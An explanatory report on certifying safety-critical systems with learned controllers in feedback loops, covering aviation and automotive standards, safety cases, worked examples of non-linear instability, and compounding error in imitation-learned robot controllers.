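# Certifying safety-critical AI systems with non-linear, feedback-driven behaviour

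## Feedback, non-linearity and certification explained

Certification is the formal judgement that a system is safe enough to use. Aircraft, cars and medical devices all go through some version of it. Traditionally, these systems were mechanisms or programs whose designers had written every rule. Many newer products contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead, and some of these components steer the product. When a neural network moves an aircraft's control surfaces, it changes the aircraft's attitude, which becomes part of the network's next input. This is feedback, and it undermines two common shortcuts in safety work: judging a part by its outputs on a fixed list of inputs, and studying changes one at a time and adding up their effects.

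### Who certifies, and on what grounds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in a process that its *How it Works* (2026) divides into seven phases. Early on, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design has to meet, including special conditions where needed. The manufacturer proposes how to show compliance (tests, analyses, inspections, simulations), then builds and flies the aircraft and corrects any problems the tests reveal. At the end, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to keep building aircraft to that design.

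US car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, whereas the state certifies airliners. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve or certify vehicles, but it tests some of them from time to time. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration certifies based on clinical trials and statistical validation, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised.

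A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The framework takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

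A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" and limits the claim to one application in one environment. An assurance case is broader and can also cover security and other properties. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides it into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence establishes the claim. Older guidelines mostly list the evidence to produce and leave the argument unstated.

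Rushby gives an example of how such an argument can go wrong. Suppose engineers show that some part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground, and in the transition between them. The conclusion that the part is safe follows only if there are no other modes, and somebody has to justify that assumption. Rushby calls a reason for doubting a step of the argument a "defeater", and recommends searching for defeaters much as engineers search for hazards. The search can never be complete, because the circumstances a system might meet are potentially infinite and the resources for exploring them are finite, so no assurance method gives an absolute guarantee.

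A "certificate" can be a regulator's document or, in mathematics, a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. *Controllable AI* (2026), which treats generative models as systems to be controlled, contrasts the mathematical kind with a benchmark score: a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed test set, and developers can overfit or game it, whereas a certificate comes with the conditions under which it can fail. A regulator might accept a mathematical certificate as one piece of evidence in a safety case, but would still need reasons to believe that the conditions hold in the real aircraft or car.

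### Plant, controller and closed loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system or process being controlled, such as an aircraft or a patient's blood sugar. The state is the list of quantities that describe the plant at a given moment, such as speed, height and pitch angle. The controller takes in the state and computes the next action. The plant and controller together form a closed loop, in which each action changes the controller's next input. In open-loop evaluation, an engineer feeds the controller a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs, so the controller's actions do not affect its later inputs.

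*Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a formal definition for the case where the controller is a neural network. Such a "neural feedback system" moves in discrete time steps, and to specify one, an engineer has to write down:

- the possible starting states
- the equations of the plant, and how the controller's outputs enter them
- the disturbances to allow for
- the network itself
- the length of a time step and the number of steps to consider
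- the goal states, and the unsafe states at each step

Most items on this list are unrelated to the network. The same trained weights can be safe with one plant and unsafe with another, so a claim that a network is safe is incomplete unless it specifies the plant.

An equilibrium is a state that the loop never leaves if it starts there. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a summary of a textbook chapter, calls an equilibrium stable if the loop stays near it after starting near it, and asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to that equilibrium. Stability and safety are separate properties. A car with a stable steering loop can still kill someone if it swerves into the oncoming lane before settling back into its own.

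### A loop in one variable

The smallest useful example has a single number *x* as its state, say the distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane in some convenient unit. The plant adds the controller's action *u* to the state:

x(next) = x + u

The controller is

u = −0.5x + 0.5x³

and substituting one into the other gives the closed loop:

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.5x³

The term −0.5x is sensible steering because it removes half the error at every step. The cubic term can represent how a learned controller deviates from sensible steering outside the range of its training data. If all the training data lay within 0.3 of the centre, the controller's output there would be within 9 per cent of −0.5x, and it would score well in an open-loop test on similar data.

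Starting at 0.9 and at 1.1, the loop behaves like this:

| Step | Start at 0.9 | Start at 1.1 | Linear prediction from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.46 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 8.67 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 330 | 0.03 |

The controller's push towards the centre is strongest at about 0.58, falls to zero at 1, and points outwards beyond that. Each step multiplies the state *x* by 0.5 + 0.5x², which is below 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1 and above 1 outside that range. The centre's region of attraction is therefore all values strictly between −1 and 1. At exactly 1 or −1 the state stays constant, but any small disturbance moves it either towards the centre or further out.

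Looking at the controller's outputs one by one would hardly reveal this. The output is −0.09 at 0.9 and +0.12 at 1.1, a difference of about 0.2, which might pass for an ordinary error on a test set. In the closed loop the error compounds, and after five steps one vehicle is nearly back at the centre and the other is at 330.

The last column of the table comes from linear analysis, the standard first tool of control engineering, which replaces the curve with its tangent at the equilibrium. Here the tangent at zero has slope 0.5, so the approximate loop is x(next) = 0.5x. This loop halves any error at each step, so it predicts recovery from every starting point. The prediction is correct near zero. According to Caltech, however, linearisation establishes stability only locally, and the slope does not show how far from zero the prediction holds. A safety case that used the slope as evidence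 of recovery from every starting point would have a defeater at 1.1.

The cubic is made up, but ordinary machines have similar boundaries. One example is a plant that drifts away if left alone, x(next) = 1.5x + u, with an actuator that cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. Full effort brings a state of 1.9 down to 1.85, but a state of 2.1 still grows to 2.15, and no controller can recover from there. A rudder with a limited turning angle has the same effect.

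The US Navy's F/A-18 fighter is a well-known real example. Under its original control law, the aircraft could enter an out-of-control motion called the falling-leaf mode, which validation had not detected. Several aircraft were lost. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) cites these losses to warn that Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers run the model from many randomly drawn conditions, can miss the highly non-linear and often unstable behaviour of flight beyond the stall. In the one-variable loop, for example, a million random starts between −0.95 and 0.95 would all recover without revealing a failure. Engineers eventually suppressed the falling-leaf mode by changing the control law. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 flight controllers to the falling-leaf mode*, later used the aircraft to test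 whether linear tools can detect an inherently non-linear failure.

So far only the starting state has varied, but a tipping point involves a change in the loop. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) defines a tipping point as a critical threshold in a system's parameters, beyond which the long-term behaviour can change qualitatively, often because of amplifying feedback. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation.

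The example shows a bifurcation if retraining gradually lowers the controller's linear coefficient. The controller is then u = −kx + 0.5x³, with *k* starting at 0.5 as before. The boundary of the region of attraction lies at √(2k), so it moves from 1 at *k* = 0.5 to 0.5 at *k* = 0.125 and 0.2 at *k* = 0.02. At *k* = 0 the region vanishes, and the system diverges from every starting point except zero. The slope at the centre is 1 − k, which stays below 1 until *k* reaches 0, so a pass-or-fail check of linear stability would still pass the controller after the safe region had shrunk to a fifth of its original width. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in environmental systems, argues more generally that tipping points undermine local performance guarantees.

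### When two things change at once

A system is non-linear when its effects are not proportional to their causes, so adding the separate effects of two changes does not give their combined effect. Non-linearity appears as a curve when there is one variable and also as interaction when there are several, in which case the order of testing matters.

Suppose a vehicle's speed is *a* and its sensor delay is *b*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The vehicle travels a distance of *a·b* before it can react, and a hazard occurs whenever that distance exceeds 0.5. If a tester raises *a* from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 0, the product stays at 0. The same happens if the tester raises *b* while *a* stays at 0. Neither test reveals the hazard, but it occurs when both factors are 0.8, a lower value than either test reached, because the product is then 0.64.

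This is a multi-directional change, in which several variables or behaviours shift together. The hazardous combinations fill about 15 per cent of the square of possible settings, but testing from zero along each axis finds none of them. The result also depends on the baseline. A tester who had held the delay at 0.6 while raising the speed would have met the hazard at a speed of about 0.83. Varying one factor at a time can find an interaction only if the other factors are held at values that reveal it, and the tester usually does not know which values those are.

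Retraining a network is almost by definition a multi-directional change, because a single update adjusts many weights and can alter the network's response to speed, delay and everything else.

### Loops between controllers, data and agents

In the literature on AI safety, "feedback" refers to at least three different loops, and a fleet of self-driving cars could contain all of them. Each car's controller acts on its own car. The company may use logs from the road to train the next version of the software. The cars also respond to one another in traffic.

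The loop in the worked example is between controller and plant. In a car or an aircraft, it runs many times a second, and engineers can often write down equations for the plant. Control theory has a settled definition of safety for this kind of loop. *Science of Safe AI* explains that engineers define a set of safe states and show that a system that starts in the set stays in it. The report also warns that neural-network policies and vision systems are difficult to verify formally, which makes this approach harder to apply.

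The feedback loop between a model and its later training data is much slower, running over weeks or years, and it passes through people. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices go into the next round of predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it was meant to forecast. Text works similarly, because the output of today's language models ends up in public data on which developers train later ones, and errors can compound over the generations. This makes certification harder because the model itself causes distribution shift, a difference between the data it was tested on and the data it receives in use. A test set collected before release does not reflect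 the changes the model causes after release.

Several agents can form an unstable loop even when each works well alone. For example, the plant x(next) = x + u can be run with a simpler controller than before, u = −1.2x. This controller overcorrects a little, but the state still settles towards zero, going from 1 to −0.2 and then 0.04. If two copies act on the same plant and neither allows for the other, they apply −2.4x together. The loop becomes x(next) = −1.4x, and the state oscillates with growing size, from 1 to −1.4, 1.96 and −2.74, even though the whole system is linear. Separate certificates for each controller alone would both be correct, but they would not cover the combination.

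Larger networks can also have cascades, in which a small local failure spreads. Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet outages, which cause further power cuts. They expect something similar among AI systems, partly because many products rely on the same few underlying models, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. They argue largely by analogy with power grids, markets and other complex systems, and say only that such dynamics "could—and perhaps already do—arise in AI". They think AI systems that operate in closed settings with few connections probably pose less severe risks, so an assessor could examine how tightly a system is connected to others.

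## What certification standards require and what they assume

Engineers wrote the certification standards for aircraft and cars around parts that people had designed and that mostly failed by breaking. The usual method is to divide the machine into pieces, make a safety argument for each piece, and then combine the arguments. Aviation has the strictest version of this method and has gone furthest in drafting rules for machine learning.

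### From hazard to approved version

The main documents for an airliner's electronics are ARP4754 on developing the aircraft and its systems, its companion ARP4761 on safety analysis, and DO-178C on software. Industry committees wrote all three, and the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept them as ways of complying with the law.

The process starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as control its pitch, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong in each phase of flight. They grade the outcome on a scale from "no effect" to "catastrophic", which in practice means losing the aircraft and the people in it. The target probability for a catastrophic outcome is at most about one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹), which regulators call "extremely improbable". In addition, no single failure may cause such an outcome.

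Regulators based the target of one failure per billion flight hours on a rough calculation. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting one in ten million among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and it is far too low for anyone to confirm by counting failures in flight.

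Engineers next build a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They also carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from a single part, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effects of each failure upwards. Suppose the aircraft loses pitch control only if two separate channels both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both failing in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

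Software does not wear out, so nobody can give it a failure rate of this kind. ARP4754 instead assigns it a Design Assurance Level (DAL), ranging from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through D, for minor effects, to E, for none. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The numerical billion-hour target therefore never applies to the code. Instead, the argument is that a sufficiently careful process leaves few dangerous errors.

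*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the four layers that DO-178C links at level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts against the applicant even if it works.

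Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the result. If the tests don't run some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

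Approval applies to one exact version. A developer who changes it has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant work. DO-330, a companion standard for the tools that developers use to build and check flight software, explicitly places the burden of proof on the applicant. As Zietsman describes it, changing a tool or its operating environment invalidates the earlier qualification by default, except for the parts the applicant can show are still valid.

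The process for cars, set out in ISO 26262, is similar. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D is the strictest. The third rating needs rethinking when there is no driver.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. If a vision system mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, there may be no broken part and no programming error, and the event does not fit naturally into a fault tree. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers then look for the unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from the known ones. The car industry therefore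 already accepts that a system can be dangerous while working as designed. Safety researchers have also developed hazard analyses for interactions between parts that are working correctly.

### Requirements and code in a trained network

Suppose that training had produced the two coefficients in the lane-keeping controller from the worked example, u = −0.5x + 0.5x³. A reviewer could trace the line of code to a requirement to keep the vehicle in its lane, but no requirement would explain why the cubic coefficient is 0.5. Because the line contains no decisions, a single test at x = 0.3 executes all of it and gives full structural coverage at every level, including Level A, even though the loop diverges when it starts from x = 1.1.

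Under these measures, one test case can also reach 100 per cent coverage of a real network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point this out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting aviation's machine-learning standard, adds that a machine produces a network's low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to a functional need.

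A typical flight-control network has fixed weights and returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Some critics say that DO-178C fails because AI is non-deterministic, but that description fits a language model that draws its next word at random, not a network of this kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, though the logic behind them comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote. An engineer can repeat any test of such a network exactly, but it is difficult to know what the test implies about other inputs.

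### Separate parts and independent failures

The standards assume that parts affect each other only through specified interfaces, so that one team can assess a part against its interface and a later team can rely on the result. ARP4754 does require testing after the parts are integrated, but those tests mostly confirm an argument that engineers have already built part by part.

A learned controller weakens this argument because nobody can call its weights safe without specifying the plant it controls. Chaining several learned components weakens it further. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical self-driving architecture in which eight vision components feed other modules, some of which may also be learned. If a developer retrains one vision component, the later modules receive a different pattern of errors from the one the developer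 tested them on. An interface specification could easily miss this difference because the data format stays the same.

Independence matters because fault trees multiply probabilities. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures in the two-channel example come from a cause that disables both, the probability of losing both channels is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the earlier figure and a hundred times the target. Aviation engineers search for common causes such as shared power supplies or wiring that runs through the same bay. With two neural networks, the shared cause might be a gap in the training data. Networks built by different teams and run on separate computers could still give the same wrong answer in rare weather, because both were trained on recordings that lacked it.

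Safety mechanisms can share a weakness too. A car approved only for clear weather needs a fog detector to keep it from operating in fog. The National Academies warn that if this detector relies on machine learning, it will also make errors. When the fog detector and the pedestrian detector use the same camera, conditions that degrade one may well degrade the other, and multiplying their error rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail together.

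Because of the feedback loop, a network's error rate can't be converted into a fixed number of failures per hour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best collision-avoidance networks in an earlier project agreed with the correct table of manoeuvres about 95 to 96 per cent of the time. The remaining errors occupy fixed regions of the input space, rather than occurring at random moments as the failure of a worn bearing might. An aircraft may therefore encounter no errors or little else, depending on how often it enters those regions. That depends partly on the controller's own earlier actions, so the hourly failure rate that a fault tree needs is a property of the whole loop.

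### What happens between the tests

No finite set of tests can cover every input, so testing relies on an assumption about the inputs between those tested. For a learned component, a National Academies study describes this assumption as a form of smoothness. If an input lies between two training examples, the correct response should lie between the responses to those examples. The study adds that this is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

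Even a smooth component can fail between two tests that it passes. In the earlier example, vehicle speed *a* and sensor delay *b* create a hazard whenever *a·b* exceeds 0.5. Tests at a = 1, b = 0.45 and at a = 0.45, b = 1 both pass, since the product is 0.45 each time. Halfway between them, both factors are 0.725 and the product is about 0.53, which is hazardous. The product changes smoothly between the two tests, but a tester who interpolated from their results would wrongly record a pass at the midpoint.

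The lane-keeping loop is a stronger example. Its controller is a smooth cubic, yet starting values just below and just above 1 lead to opposite outcomes. Evidence that a controller is smooth therefore provides little information by itself about the loop's outcome.

In the collision-avoidance work, engineers replaced the assumption with exhaustive checking. The next-generation airborne collision avoidance system, ACAS X, chooses manoeuvres from tables that take up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, whereas the latest variants of one widely used flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained small networks to imitate the tables of two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They then compared each network with its table at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The aircraft's computer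 checks these stored answers first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

The best networks were right on at least 97 per cent of the points, and the lists of exceptions covered the rest. Together they shrank one table almost a thousandfold and the other more than tenfold, with no errors on the grid. In effect this restores the old kind of evidence, because the table is a complete written requirement and the engineers have checked the system against every line of it. But a real aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, and according to the study, its exhaustive check certifies agreement only at individual points, whereas an earlier method certified whole regions. Agreement also does not show that the table itself is safe. If following the table leads two aircraft to collide, the network will reproduce that fault. Few learned controllers come with such a table.

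### Whether the tests represent use

Requirements-based testing depends on test conditions resembling those in service. Machine learning depends on this resemblance in both training and testing. Several of the National Academies' findings describe how the resemblance can fail.

Training usually minimises the average error, which rare situations barely affect. If a situation makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and the model gets it wrong half the time, that adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error. The study's Finding 3-8 is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The study recommends setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario and engineering the training data to meet it. That would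 help with the scenarios listed, but no list can be complete in an open world, which the study defines as one where new things keep turning up even inside the approved conditions.

Finding 3-7 concerns assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. A careful design includes a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers test it by leaving some unusual objects out of the training data and checking whether the detector flags them. The result is meaningful only if those objects are a fair sample of the novelties the system will meet later, which nobody can establish in advance. Detectors that flag when a system has left its approved operating conditions have a milder form of the same problem, and the study suggests that independent teams collect the test data for them.

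This weakness is structural because, according to the National Academies, a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it the same way as them, leaving no difference for the detector to pick up.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, can find highly effective controllers for complex non-linear systems, but the study warns that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. Standards that assess training and test data do not address this problem very well, because a controller generates much of its own future input. A test set that represented the old controller's flights may not represent those of the new one.

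### A frozen version in a changing world

Freezing the approved version lets engineers know which weights the aircraft is using and reproduce the outputs after an accident, but the rest of the loop can still change. For example, the controller u = −1.2x settles quickly when it runs alone. If a new actuator doubles the effect of each command, the loop becomes as unstable as it was with two copies of the controller, even though the controller is still the approved version.

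In practice, change control would catch a new actuator, because somebody has to order and install it, but new types of vehicle on the road and slow wear happen without a change request. The National Academies conclude that systems in open worlds need an "outer loop" in which developers detect novelties, collect data and retrain. This is hard to reconcile with a process that assesses every new version from scratch, because developers have to update the evidence for each new set of weights. Without retraining, however, the model's tests gradually go out of date.

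### What the new aviation rules add

The new rules keep the old process and insert a second one inside it. Engineers draw the old process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds another V for collecting data, training and checking the model, which gives a W. The evidence from this inner V is called learning assurance. Reviewers who used to trace code to requirements now trace a model to the data and training run that produced it. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of a learned model cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

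In its guidance, EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its test set. These are sensible for a model that classifies runway signs but harder to use for a controller. The usual bounds assume that each new input comes independently from the same distribution as the test data, but in a closed loop each input depends on the previous output.

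A joint committee is preparing the industry standard ED-324, which its American co-publisher, SAE, calls ARP6983. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA is developing binding rules in parallel. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

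| | ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | EASA NPA 2025-07 | FAA, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | Proposal, comments closed | Existing rules plus individual agreements |
| Learning methods | Supervised, offline | Supervised and unsupervised | Trained models that no longer change |
| Criticality | Up to DAL C | No potentially catastrophic failures | Low-criticality uses first |
| Learning in service | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded from initial approvals |

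The ED-324 column is based on a draft from August 2025. The learning methods for the European proposal come from Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and the exclusions come from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site. The most important exclusion is that certified systems may not learn continuously during operations, which EASA confirmed in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain these systems offline and introduce the result through a controlled and documented change.

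The aviation rules exclude models that keep changing after approval, but "online learning" can also mean any training in which examples arrive one after another. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA. A developer could train a model like this in the laboratory and then freeze it. Agogino and colleagues limit their recommendations to static networks and leave open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

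The first issue of ED-324 is restricted to supervised learning. It would not cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, in a simulator, even if the developer froze the model before flight so that it never learned in service. The working group plans a separate analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. EASA (2026) has begun to address reinforcement learning in the draft third issue of its concept paper, a guidance document that it put out for comment until 12 August 2026.

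A learned controller for an aircraft's pitch would therefore be too critical for the first set of rules to cover, and its training method would probably exclude it too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The two regulators also differ over what to examine. The FAA has objected that ED-324 concentrates on the development process, when the evidence should concern the model used in flight. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA's emphasis seems better for a component in a feedback loop, because a well-documented training process can still produce an unstable controller. But most of the properties it lists describe the model alone, without the system it controls.

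### Rules for learned parts in cars

The road industry has taken a less restrictive approach. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less consensus. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data sets, and the argument that links the evidence to the safety claim. After release, it relies on field monitoring and on the developer to retrain and re-approve the component where necessary.

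UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, is built around the safety case, and the National Academies cite it as a good example of how to document one. It does not prescribe particular design methods, so a manufacturer that wanted its cars to learn while driving would have to make its own case that every version the learning could produce is safe. That would be much harder than making the case for one frozen version, but UL 4600 does not rule out such learning, whereas the aviation proposals would.

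### The case that the gap is narrower

Engineers certified feedback systems long before neural networks existed, and all of those systems were non-linear to some degree. Flight-control engineers have tools other than structural coverage and fault trees, though critics of the standards sometimes write as if they didn't. The lane-keeping examples are simple enough to show what these tools can do.

A gain margin is the factor by which the effect of a controller's commands could grow before the loop became unstable. For u = −1.2x on the plant x(next) = x + u, multiplying the effect by *g* gives x(next) = (1 − 1.2g)x, which is stable only while *g* stays below about 1.67. Flight-control engineers usually ask for a margin of at least two, so they would have rejected this controller at the design stage. Running two copies of it on the same plant is equivalent to setting g = 2. The usual margin requirement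 would therefore have prevented both the instability between two controllers and the instability from the doubled actuator, even if nobody had foreseen either.

The margin is a linear tool, so it does not reveal that the cubic controller diverges beyond 1. Near the centre, that controller acts like u = −0.5x, which has a comfortable margin of four. Engineers would therefore fall back on a restricted envelope, for example by approving the vehicle only for deviations of up to 0.6. From 0.6 the loop moves to 0.41 in one step, so gusts that add at most 0.19 at each step cannot push the vehicle out of the approved range, let alone past 1.

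Flight testing adds a third protection. Test pilots start in the middle of the envelope and move outwards in small steps, comparing each result with the prediction before continuing. This would probably work with the cubic controller. After one control step, 55 per cent of a deviation of 0.3 remains, compared with 75 per cent of a deviation of 0.7 and 91 per cent of a deviation of 0.9. Recovery slows visibly well before it fails, so a competent test team would stop.

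Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for it under current rules, which were not relaxed for the neural network. Cofer, a co-author, works at Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant, but the FAA did approve the agreement. Christensen and colleagues cite other work that made learned components compatible with conventional processes up to DAL C, including one that recognises runway signs, but they say the standard methods are insufficient at higher levels.

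These examples only partly close the gap. The Collins network is a level D advisory function, and its output affects the aircraft only through a pilot. The envelope calculation for the cubic controller took one line because the controller's formula is known and has one input. Bounding a network's output over the whole envelope requires specialised verification software. Sluggish recovery is a warning only if the controller deteriorates gradually. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at their edges, and their response can change abruptly from one piece to the next, so a test pilot might get no warning. Conventional methods have limits even for control laws written by people, as when validation of the F/A-18 missed the falling-leaf mode.

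The size of the gap depends largely on the controller's inputs. A frozen network that receives half a dozen measured quantities, such as speed, height and pitch rate, is fairly close to what flight-control engineers already handle. They can compute its margins at many operating points and restrict its envelope, and they may be able to bound its output between those points. They have no comparable list of operating points for a network that steers from camera images. The National Academies note that it is not even clear how to specify formally that an image contains a car.

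## How learned controllers fail inside a feedback loop

Developers usually test camera-based steering networks in open loop, on recorded data. A network can do almost perfectly on such a test and still fail in closed loop.

In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) compressed a 12-layer network for controlling robot arms into an 8-layer one, keeping 86 per cent of its parameters, and compared the two on 600 held-out recordings. The smaller network had 99.6 per cent of the original's accuracy in predicting the gripper's action, and the same error in the direction of movement. Each network then controlled a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the compressed network in none. In 24 attempts that Jia logged in detail, the compressed network moved the aubergine 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the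 basket. Neither network was learning during these attempts.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) looked for the same gap on a real robot arm, training four types of network to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then running 82 trained versions 930 times in all. The type with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. This reversal arose partly because the types were scored over different numbers of future steps. But even within a single type, held-out error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did.

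### Small errors that compound

These robots learned largely by imitation. An expert performed the task, and developers trained the network to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. The test recordings also came from expert runs. When the network acts by itself, a mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited. It has had no training there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

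Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εT²

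If mistakes did not affect later steps, the limit would be εT. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, εT is 0.01 and εT² is 1.

The difference comes from what happens after the first mistake. In 100 steps, about one run in a hundred contains a mistake. If the mistake spoils only its own step, the average loss is 0.01. If it spoils up to 100 steps, the average loss can approach 1, though a more careful count gives about half that because later mistakes leave fewer steps to spoil. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction becomes part of the next input. Its formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes for these values.

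The bound is a worst case and assumes nothing about recovery, so a loop that tends to return to familiar states will do much better. It also treats every action as either right or wrong, and it uses the true error rate, which a finite test set can only estimate. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) offers a more gradual model, in which each error raises the error rate by a fixed amount. A rate that starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.1 each time reaches 1 after ten errors, and every action after that is wrong.

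Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train the network on expert runs and then let it act. The expert labels each state the network reaches with the action they would have taken, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. After enough rounds, the bound becomes roughly uTε plus a constant, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to T, but if the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The value of ε now depends on the states the learned controllers visited, which may be harder than the expert's, so a developer can't carry over the earlier 0.0001.

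In one experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game, making five decisions a second from the screen image. When they trained it only on a human expert's laps, adding more laps did not help. The laps were nearly alike and did not teach the controller to recover from its own mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about one lap of data, the controller never fell off the track. For an aircraft, collecting such data means letting a flawed controller fly, so developers would have to do it in a simulator or with a pilot ready to take over.

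Jia's repair also relied on data from the setting where the robot had to work. The compressed network still had no successes after further training on the original mixture of recordings, or after training with extra recordings from a similar robot set-up. When Jia replaced half the training data with successful runs by the original network in the test simulator, the compressed network succeeded in 18 of 36 held-out attempts, against 17 of 36 for the original network. These runs came from the original network, whereas DAgger would have used runs by the compressed network. Compounding error may therefore be only part of the explanation for the collapse.

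### Exponential growth with continuous actions

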